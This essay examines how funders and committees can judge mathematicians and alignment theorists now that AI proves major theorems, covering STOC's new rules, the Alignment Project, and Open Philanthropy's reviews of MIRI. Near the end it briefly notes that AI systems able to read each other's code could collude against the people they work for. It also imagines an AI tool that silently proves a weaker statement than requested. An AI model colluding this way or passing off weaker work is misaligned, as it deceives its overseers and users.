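In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that the speeds in them can become infinite under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) adds that this took millions of dollars of computing on models that nobody outside the company could use. The proof is therefore better evidence of the company's budget than of the mathematical ability of whoever ran the agents, though that person may be a superb mathematician.

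OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some puzzles nearly all the constraints can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture states that telling the two kinds apart is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied OpenAI's proof with an AI model and other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and then explained it in two whiteboard talks. Her colleague Aaronson wrote that she probably understands the proof as well as anyone does, although she studied it after OpenAI had released it.

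Grant panels will more often see smaller cases, like that of Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell who works on the mathematics of queues. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) says that an OpenAI model proved a fairly well-known conjecture in his field for him at the first attempt. After AI solved a significant open problem for him, he spent three weeks with his advisor reworking the proof until the main idea was clear. Reworking it took mathematical skill, but a panel that saw only the theorem and his name would probably credit him with the skill of finding the proof.

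Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI produced. That is reasonable for journals, whose readers want good mathematics, but it would leave hiring committees and funders to work out what the author did.

### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes?

Even the people closest to a proof can disagree about where it came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. According to Live Science, OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

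On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that speeds can become infinite, this time with no outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes it as heavily AI-assisted. The proof doesn't settle who had the September idea first, and it is uncertain evidence of what the two mathematicians can do without AI, since an outsider can't tell which steps were theirs.

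A computer can check every line of a proof, but the check doesn't show whose idea it was. In older priority disputes, mathematicians could compare dated drafts and ask who had attended which talk. In this dispute, some of the relevant evidence is in the records of an AI company that is itself a party.

Baker declined to take sides but complained that much of the news coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had contributed key ideas. A funder who looked only at the names on the final proofs would miss them too, even though it should want to fund people who supply the ideas behind a breakthrough.

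### The new rules at STOC

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the most selective. *Explaining the New Policies*, by STOC's program committee, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee's 99 members debated this intensely, then adopted several experimental rules for the 2027 conference.

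| Rule | Committee's main reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Each author may appear on at most five submissions | Reviewers need time to discuss each paper | Students with a very active advisor may lose out |
| Reviewers see the authors' names | Authors should stand behind their work | Reviewers may favour famous authors |
| The organizers make all submissions public | Authors should submit finished papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality | Authors may hold back results they still hope to extend |
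| An author must explain the paper in a 20–30 minute video | Authors should understand their results | Reviewers may mark down people who aren't native speakers of English |
| Everyone may use AI but should disclose it | AI can help with research, writing and checking | It isn't clear what reviewers should do with the information |

Lance Fortnow, a theorist who has chaired a computer science department, raised several of these objections in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). STOC had hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2023, but Fortnow never liked anonymous review and is happy for reviewers to see names. But the finance experiment gives some reason for concern, because reviewers were much harsher on Vernon Smith's paper when they saw only his junior coauthor's name. The committee is accepting more risk of status bias so that it has authors who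 can answer for their work.

The committee is also inconsistent about the video. In explaining its policies, it says that reviewers mainly evaluate the paper. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let a reviewer reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. That rule could exclude a brilliant author who explains things badly. It could also miss a fluent author who reads out a script that an AI wrote, although Fortnow thinks reviewers would usually notice. Live questions would be a better test, but with this many papers they would take far more of the reviewers' time.

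In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Fortnow's co-blogger Gasarch (2026) understands the disclosure rule to mean that reviewers won't hold AI use against authors, so authors have no reason to lie. But he can't see why the committee would then want to know. If reviewers did use the disclosures to judge people, authors would start to word them strategically.

In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) accepts that the publication system has urgent problems, but warns senior mathematicians against hoping that slightly different rules will let them carry on much as before.

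### Did AI cause the flood of papers?

The two previous STOC conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. In November, STOC's public list showed 1,665, about twice as many as before, despite a limit of five per author. Submissions to two other theory conferences had grown by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, went from 20,000 to 60,000.

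These totals don't prove that AI caused the increase, though it is the obvious explanation. ICLR had already grown by two-thirds the year before. Researchers also resubmit rejected papers, so when conferences reject more, later conferences receive more submissions even if nobody is writing faster. Fortnow (2026) says in *How Will We Judge?* that even before AI, theory students and young professors were splitting their work into the smallest publishable pieces because committees counted papers.

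Preprints give somewhat better evidence, since they don't depend on one conference's rules. Harlev found that monthly mathematics preprints had almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics, and had risen less in algebraic geometry. If AI models turned out to be strongest in the fields that grew most, that would suggest that AI was the cause. Harlev doesn't know how much of the growth is careless work and how much comes from people solving real problems faster.

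STOC could use its disclosures to investigate this, which would give Gasarch a reason for collecting them. The committee could count how many of the 1,665 papers relied on AI for their main proofs, and how many came from people who had never submitted before. The disclosures would be more honest if reviewers never saw them.

Funders should be equally careful when interpreting their own figures. The ERC's panels have become busier, and AI has made proposals quicker to write. But researchers also apply more often when other funders cut their budgets, and more of them reapply when success rates are low.

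### Three papers and a conversation

A group of theory faculty has proposed new hiring guidelines, which Fortnow quotes and mostly endorses. Hiring committees would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, which the candidate would choose. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

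The limit removes the reward for producing many papers, but it can't show who had the ideas in the three a candidate submits, which could all be excellent proofs by an AI. The second guideline therefore matters more, but following it takes more work. When Fortnow chaired his department, he asked each candidate to submit a single paper, and he isn't sure someone always read it.

The date also favours people with long careers. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2016 can show ten years of earlier papers, while a student who started in 2025 has little to offer beyond the three. This may be sensible, because the earlier papers are more informative about their authors, but it puts the student at a disadvantage through no fault of their own.

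European committees have more experience with short lists. The ERC and the German and Dutch national funders consider only a short list of publications. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts says every hiring committee she has sat on asked for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. She argues that applicants who expect this have no reason to write a mediocre fourth paper. Her argument addresses the number of papers well, but a list of three is also easier for one person with a good AI model to fill.

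### What funders have done so far

Most funders' rules on AI concern who writes the proposal. In December 2023 the NSF encouraged applicants to state how they had used generative AI, and forbade reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. The ERC lets applicants use AI but holds them fully responsible for what they submit. Since September 2025 the NIH has refused applications substantially developed by AI and limited each researcher to six applications a year, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round.

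These rules don't cover how a panel should interpret a list of recent theorems. The NSF now invites mathematicians to use AI and computer-checked proofs where appropriate, but it still accepts publications as a measure of success, so an applicant can meet that measure with papers that an AI largely produced. That may be good for mathematics, but the papers will be weaker evidence of the applicant's ability when a panel reads their next proposal.

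The Simons Foundation's *Leaders Explore How AI Is Transforming Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a summit where the foundation discussed the subject. Neither the foundation nor the Institute for Advanced Study seems to have announced a change in how it judges mathematicians. The foundation will have to decide fairly soon whether to make one, because its last Investigators come up for evaluation before the end of 2028. By then, about half of their five years will have fallen after July 2026.

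Harvard CMSA's report urges funding agencies to put students and early-career mathematicians first. It also suggests that, for now, departments might accept research statements without future plans, presumably because nobody can predict which problems AI will soon solve. Funders should hesitate to drop the plan from newcomers' proposals. In the earlier weighting model, AI has made newcomers' already noisy records noisier, so without a plan a panel would have very little to judge by.

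### Which evidence still shows ability?

Work from before 2026 is the easiest to interpret. In 2022, Nathan Williams and three colleagues found a uniform proof about noncrossing arrangements. It is as good evidence of their ability now as it was then, because no AI could have found it for them. But such evidence gets older every year, and it shows a talent for finding proofs, which matters less if AI can find them. Newcomers will soon have no such evidence, and someone who finishes a doctorate in 2027 can apply for ERC Starting Grants until 2037.

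Interviewers can test whether applicants understand their newer work. The STOC committee expects that authors who don't understand their papers will struggle to explain why they studied the problem or what the natural next steps are, and both would be good questions to ask. An interviewer can also remove one assumption from a theorem and ask where the proof breaks. The ERC could use part of its existing interviews for such questions, but the NSF relies on written proposals and would have to add an interview.

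Moshkovitz's talks show the limit of this test. She could explain the proof superbly because she had studied it, so a good explanation doesn't show that the speaker found the idea. Whether that matters depends on what the funder wants. If AI finds most proofs, someone who can work out what they mean and what to ask next may be a better person to fund than someone who found proofs quickly.

When AI can prove theorems, the choice of problems matters more. Tao, quoted by Baker, points out that mathematicians usually pose problems because working on them leads to new ideas, not because they badly want the answers. He worries that solving them too early with AI could leave the field worse off. Scientific American describes a declaration by mathematicians who similarly fear that technology companies will pick problems that show off their models. A funder could therefore ask applicants which problems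 they decided against, and why a solution to the chosen one would help other people.

Good taste in problems is hard to verify, though. Reviewers already disagree about what is important, and an applicant can ask an AI for promising questions as well as answers. Dated evidence helps here too. The ten problems and four conjectures in Williams's 2022 proposal are certainly human work, and specialists can now check which proved fruitful. A funder may have to wait several years to learn the same about new questions.

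Letters can supply what a paper leaves out if the writer saw the work being done. For example, a funder can use a collaborator's recollection that the applicant suggested the key definition in March, before anyone had asked an AI. General praise was never very useful. Fortnow says that computer scientists write the most positive letter they can without lying, so readers have to discount it, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated as well. A funder could ask letter writers for two or three specific episodes and call them about any that matter to the decision.

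But people who work alone have no such witnesses, which makes people like Zhang harder to find. In 2013 Zhang, then an unknown lecturer, overcame his thin record by submitting a correct proof. An editor who received the same proof from a stranger today would reasonably wonder whether an AI had written it. An hour's conversation with a specialist would settle much of that doubt, and take far less time than the four days Friedlander and Iwaniec spent checking Zhang's argument.

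## How do alignment funders judge theoretical proposals now?

A funder of theoretical alignment research has to judge whether the mathematics is good and whether it would help make AI systems safer. Mathematicians can answer the first question without knowing anything about AI safety. Few people can answer both questions, and some of them are applicants for the same funding.

### The Alignment Project

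The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Its priorities included theoretical fields such as cryptography, information theory and computational complexity (the study of how hard problems are for computers), according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the complexity theorist Andrea Lincoln joined the project's advisory board, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

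The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked applicants to start with an expression of interest, using up to 500 words for the problem and how they would solve it, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also linked to a career profile and listed the five most relevant things they and their collaborators had produced. Reviewers judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and whether the team was likely to deliver. They considered track record only when judging whether the team was likely to deliver.

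Williams would have found this harder than applying to the NSF. To be actionable, a proposal needed "clear, tangible outputs". The institute pays most grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and at the end of a project its staff check whether grantees have met all the agreed outcomes. A theorist could accept this if the outcomes were activities, such as writing up which definitions of corrigibility she tried and why each one failed, but not if they were theorems. The institute negotiates the reporting schedule separately for each project, so a lot depends on the staff member involved.

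Projects may also get less time than the three years Williams had. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether "the four-to-six-month project duration" is a strict limit.

Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a Research Sponsor assigned by the institute. This helps a mathematician who has never worked on AI, but it makes the final proposal weaker evidence of the applicant's own judgement. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the revised proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria.

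The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most one applicant in eight reached the second stage, but about 60% of those who did got a grant. The institute rejected most applicants on the basis of 1,200 words or fewer, and its original timetable allowed a week for that first round of selection.

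The institute highlighted three of the winners. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein, a string theorist, and Surya Ganguli test a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. Their outstanding records in other fields are good evidence that they can do theory, but weaker evidence that they will pick questions that matter for AI safety.

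The third project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also on the advisory board. The board may have had no say in that grant, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. The application guidance gives no rule on conflicts of interest among reviewers, although the institute may well have one.

The AI Security Institute had planned another round for summer 2026. It now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar program is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

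### Foundations and individual donors

Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has also asked for a short expression of interest before a full proposal. Its 2025 request for AI safety research listed areas of interest, each with eligibility criteria and suggested projects. Most of the areas were experimental, but one was the theory of inductive biases, which are a learning method's built-in preferences for some solutions over others. A list like this makes relevance easier to judge, but a theorist whose question isn't on it has to argue at greater length that the question is relevant.

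The Long-Term Future Fund has mostly made smaller grants, often to individuals without an academic post, so someone with Yitang Zhang's record in 2010 could at least have applied. A few fund managers vote on each application and ask people they know for advice when they need it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It asks several recommenders how valuable it would be to give each applicant each further dollar. A computer program then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend the money on whatever they value most. An applicant can therefore do well with one enthusiastic recommender even if the rest are indifferent, whereas a panel that averaged scores might reject them.

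| Funder | First application | Who judges | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Up to 1,200 words and five past outputs | Expert reviewers, a moderation board and the funders | £50,000 to £1 million per project |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 request | Short expression of interest | Its own grant staff | About $40 million planned for the whole request |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Online form | Fund managers, by vote | Often a few months' to a year's pay for one person |
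| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Application from an organisation | Recommenders, then the donors | Often several hundred thousand dollars |

### Did the first big round copy physics?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a grant round for AI safety in 2015 with money from Elon Musk. Two of FLI's founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, had earlier started the Foundational Questions Institute to fund unconventional physics. No public document seems to show that they reused its procedure for the AI safety grants, so the shared founders are only circumstantial evidence that they did. A resemblance between the two procedures would prove little, because most sciences commonly sort applications in stages with expert advice.

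According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, its program officer read the first-round applications to FLI with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisors and now head of Anthropic. They concluded that FLI's $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy offered to add money, which let it use the existing applications instead of asking for new ones.

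### Reviewing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

A year later Open Philanthropy made the best documented attempt to apply academic review to alignment theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit outside mainstream academia, had spent about three years on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI's annual budget was then about $2 million.

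MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked for more work by newer staff because it wanted to know what additional researchers would achieve. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, such as the probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7. The common-sense answer is about one in ten, but ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the digit is already fixed even though we haven't calculated it. The fifth result was about software that checks proofs about software much like itself.

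Open Philanthropy asked eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student) and four technical advisors (Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) to judge MIRI's results. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints the request Soares received as MIRI's director, which shows that the two groups had different jobs. The outside reviewers judged the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and whether the results improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisors judged how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more such results would reduce the risks from AI, so an expert in logic could serve as an outside reviewer without having an opinion about AI risk.

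Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the three finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

| Paper | Outside reviewers on the mathematics | Advisors on its promise for safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | About 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | One rated it fairly typical of safety research, the other less promising than usual |
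| *Inductive Coherence* | One found it correct but uninteresting; the other was "not extremely impressed" | Somewhere between no special relevance and less promising than usual |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | One thought an expert could replicate it in a couple of weeks; the other gave a good graduate student a day or two | No special relevance, or less promising than usual |

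The two outside reviewers of the third paper also disagreed about its novelty. The paper is about how to learn from results that arrive late, with no limit on the delay. One reviewer listed nine earlier works on delayed results, some of which, the reviewer noted, already allowed unlimited delays. The other believed that nobody else had studied unlimited delays. A short conversation between them could have settled the question.

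The first of these reviewers also found gaps in the proofs, and MIRI later published clarifications. Even Soares, MIRI's director, had trouble predicting what specialists would admire. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He had also given the paper on self-checking software only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it got the warmest review of all.

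Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a day. They concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, about what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within 20 years by deep learning, which trains large neural networks. They were right to take that possibility seriously, because deep learning produced today's most capable systems.

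### MIRI's defence

Soares accepted many of the criticisms and agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was especially compelling by itself. The first gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The second gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit of π has come up so far. MIRI was interested in the fact that the obvious methods for the two tasks didn't fit together. The attempt to combine them led to logical induction, the fifth result, which no outside reviewer saw because MIRI hadn't yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy sent out papers one at a time, which made it hard for anyone outside to see this connection.

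Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had made a broader objection before the reviews came in. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." The question about how long a graduate student would need could therefore penalise the most important work. The objection has some merit, since a good definition often looks obvious once somebody has written it down.

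MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Suppose a reviewer is unimpressed 80% of the time when there has been real progress and 95% of the time when there hasn't. A funder who thought real progress was 50% likely should then lower that only to 46% after one unimpressed review. If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy learned little from the reviews about MIRI's progress, but it also had no good evidence that the progress was real. Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to its methods.

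### A grant despite the verdict

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and said it would probably renew the grant the following year. It wasn't sure of its assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was writing about it in depth. It also wanted to bring more researchers and a wider range of approaches into the field, and to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they spent on the review.

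So the grant rested largely on MIRI's history and potential, and much less on the papers. Open Philanthropy said this openly, unlike the NSF panels that recommended badly written proposals from people with strong records. It also admitted that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose $500,000 because that best signalled its attitude. The 12 reviewers had helped to rule out the top of the range, but their reviews did not determine the exact amount.

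### One favourable opinion in 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence for the grant was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. The work treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. MIRI showed how to set the prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's research.

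Open Philanthropy said that one such review would not normally lead it to make a grant of that size, but it still had its original reasons for supporting MIRI. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. On balance, its advisors' views still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

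For a claim of that kind, one well-informed enthusiast can reasonably outweigh several sceptics. Suppose eight advisors each put the chance of extreme value at 1%, and a ninth, equally well qualified, puts it at 30%. A panel that decided by majority vote would reject the proposal, but the ninth estimate raises the average from 1% to just over 4%, which could justify a grant if success would be worth a great deal.

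A funder who keeps asking reviewers will eventually find an enthusiast, even for mediocre work. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre piece of work, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 12 reviewers will love it. Open Philanthropy guarded against this by setting demanding requirements for the reviewer, but it didn't say how many such people it had consulted. It also didn't publish the favourable review, so outsiders can't check the argument that persuaded it, although they can read the less favourable reviews from 2016.

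Even so, Open Philanthropy didn't want MIRI to depend on it completely. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that a further increase would depend partly on finding enough other donors to keep Open Philanthropy's share at half or less, which gave those donors' judgement some weight too. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years on the recommendation of a committee that saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before.

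### How often do safety researchers agree?

If the 2016 reviewers disagreed about MIRI partly because its work was so unusual, safety researchers might agree more about ordinary proposals in their own field. Baig, Joren and Benton collected evidence on this in *TASTE* (2026) while building a test of whether AI models can judge safety research.

*TASTE* recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. One commenter on the LessWrong version doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion.

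Baig and colleagues built the final test's 92 pairs of proposals from researchers' scores, not from direct comparisons. They kept a pair only if one researcher had scored both proposals with strong confidence after discussion, and had put them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. To estimate how well other experts would do, they used scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first one. Leaving out ties, those scores favoured the same proposal as the first researcher's 77% of the time.

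The 77% is therefore a rate of agreement on unusually clear cases. It doesn't measure how often experts pick the better proposal, because nobody carried out the research to find out which was better. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. It rose to 68% only among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and there were just 65 such comparisons. A funder could ask reviewers how sure they are and give less weight to the unsure ones. But reviewers may be most confident when the choice is easy, in which case this would help least with the close calls that the funder most needs to settle.

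The 53% is low, but single reviewers at the NSF may not have done much better. If their scores followed bell curves, the agreement the Coles and Simon found in solid-state physics implies that two reviewers would have ranked a random pair of proposals in the same order about 59% of the time. The *TASTE* researchers also had a harder task in one respect, because they were comparing proposals that the same model had written in answer to the same question, after a selection process had removed the weaker ones.

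Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Those differences are harder to resolve by discussion, and MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisors disagreed over the same kinds of question.

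All the proposals in the 92 pairs are for experiments, not theory. Experts might agree more about theoretical proposals, since they can check any mathematics an applicant has already done, or less, since these proposals often depend on what AI systems will be like many years from now. Nobody seems to have run the same test on theoretical proposals, though a funder could do so with applications it has already received.

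## What can alignment funders borrow, and where does the comparison fail?

All four institutions trust experts to judge research that nobody can schedule. In mathematics, conditions favour this approach. Other people can check a grantee's proofs, and specialists largely agree on which problems matter. Most reviewers have no stake in the applicant's success. Universities pay most of the salaries, and nobody needs the theorem by a particular date. An alignment funder who drops milestones without these conditions takes a bigger risk.

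### Can other people check the work?

Leading alignment researchers disagree about how well the field can evaluate its own research. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating research is easier than producing it, in alignment as elsewhere. Paul Christiano, one of the advisors who judged MIRI's papers in 2016, made the same argument about checking research done by AI systems in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had claimed in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the field couldn't recognise real progress if it happened.

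They may be right about different kinds of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They can check some research by experiment and some by formal methods such as proof. They can judge the rest, which he calls conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it. He puts work on the nature of agency in this group, along with philosophy and futurism, where disagreements tend to last. Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, was mainly asking whether people could trust alignment research done by AI, but funders have the same trouble judging research done by people.

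A reviewer can check a proof about logical uncertainty line by line, and one of MIRI's reviewers found gaps this way. No such procedure exists for deciding whether a definition of corrigibility captures what people want from a machine that accepts correction.

When a result is hard to judge, funders can reasonably give more weight to the researcher's track record. In mathematics, that record consists of proofs that other people have checked. But a conceptual alignment researcher's record consists of earlier arguments, which were as hard to judge as the new ones. Track records are therefore least reliable for conceptual work, which is where alignment funders most need them.

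### Do experts agree about what matters?

Researchers in most fields pick problems that look just within reach. Christiano points out that people chose alignment because it was important, without any assurance that it could be solved. A mathematics panel can ask for partial results and still end up with good problems, but an alignment panel that does the same may end up with easy ones.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks this has already happened. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on how to get a model to report what it knows, learns why the problem is hard, sees that she isn't making progress and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem and produces a toy result. His funders renew his grant because they can see that result, though his contribution to safety is hard to measure.

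Renewing only the grants that have produced something tangible could quickly change a field. Suppose 100 researchers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. Each year, 10% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones have something tangible to show, and the funder renews only their grants. After two rounds, one person is still working on a hard problem and 36 are working on easy ones, even though the funder never preferred easy problems.

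Wentworth doesn't show that most alignment researchers resemble Bob, and says he isn't trying to. One later reviewer of his essay replied that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritisation of tractable work, and that he was mostly complaining about other people's taste. Another found his account of incentives insightful. Christiano, who rejects much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, agrees with him that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties. People seem to agree fairly widely that much of the work has this problem, but they agree much less about which work does.

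### Reviewers, salaries and deadlines

Alignment funders can easily find independent reviewers for the mathematics in a proposal. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so plenty of people outside the established alignment groups can judge an argument in complexity theory or economics. Far fewer can judge whether the result would help with safety, and many of them work for organisations that apply for the same money or for companies that build AI systems.

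The missing salary matters because a professor whose idea fails still has a job, while someone living on a six-month grant has to apply again almost at once. The next application can then act as a milestone, as a Simons renewal review can. A funder who wants an independent researcher to have a mathematician's freedom has to pay for job security as well as research.

Alignment also has a deadline, although nobody knows when it is. Mathematicians will still value a proof that arrives ten years late, but an alignment result may arrive after companies have built the systems it was meant to make safe. According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), by May 2026 AI could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about sixteen hours, succeeding about half the time. Levine adds that this task length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with faster growth recently.

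Suppose a five-year project and a one-year project each have a 40% chance of success, but success would be worth 10 units for the long project and 3 for the short one. Their expected values also depend on how likely other developments are to make each project irrelevant before it finishes.

| Chance each year that events make the work useless | Five-year project | One-year project |
|---|---|---|
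| 0% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A deadline therefore weakens the case for long projects but doesn't rule them out. Theorists can partly protect themselves by proving results that don't depend on how today's models work. Faster AI also helps, because a model may finish in a week a proof that would have taken a year. That leaves people with more of the conceptual work, which is the hardest part for a funder to judge.

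### When a correct theorem isn't enough

Mathematicians count an important theorem as a success even if nobody ever uses it. Levine, a mathematician, recalls William Thurston's view that the purpose of the profession is to advance human understanding of mathematics. The Alignment Project instead seeks work that would stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or ways to design systems that don't attempt them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. Proving a theorem can contribute to either aim but doesn't by itself achieve it.

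A theorem about cooperation shows how large the gap can be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In one version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

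Six researchers, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, proved that two FairBots cooperate, though it might seem that they would wait for each other forever. If there were a proof of the statement "both FairBots cooperate" (*S*), each FairBot would eventually find it and cooperate, so *S* would be true. The axioms are strong enough to prove that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, whenever the axioms prove this about a statement, they also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof of *S*, and both programs find it and cooperate. FairBot also can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, provided the axioms prove only true things about the programs.

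Other researchers have since checked arguments of this kind in Lean, so the mathematics is about as secure as it could be. Its value for safety is much less clear. Levine notes that AI systems able to read each other's code could also use that transparency to collude against the people they work for. The theorem might help people design cooperative machines or recognize that two supposedly independent machines could conspire, and checking the proof can't show which use will matter more.

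A correct proof can also prove the wrong statement. Levine imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians and returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the user wanted. Alignment theorists run the same risk when they formalize "does what people intend".

Suppose a proposal has an 80% chance of producing its theorem. If it does, there is a 25% chance that the definitions fit real AI systems, and if they fit, a 30% chance that developers use the result. The grant then has a 6% chance of making a system safer. A mathematics panel could assess the first probability very well and be unable to assess the other two. Raising the first to 100% would increase the overall chance only to 7.5%, while doubling the chance that the definitions fit would increase it to 12%.

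### Alignment theory that is ordinary mathematics

These difficulties don't affect all alignment theory equally. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a mathematician who considers many unsolved problems in AI safety "substantively mathematical". Levine's survey supports this view with open problems that he thinks mathematicians can attempt without a background in safety.

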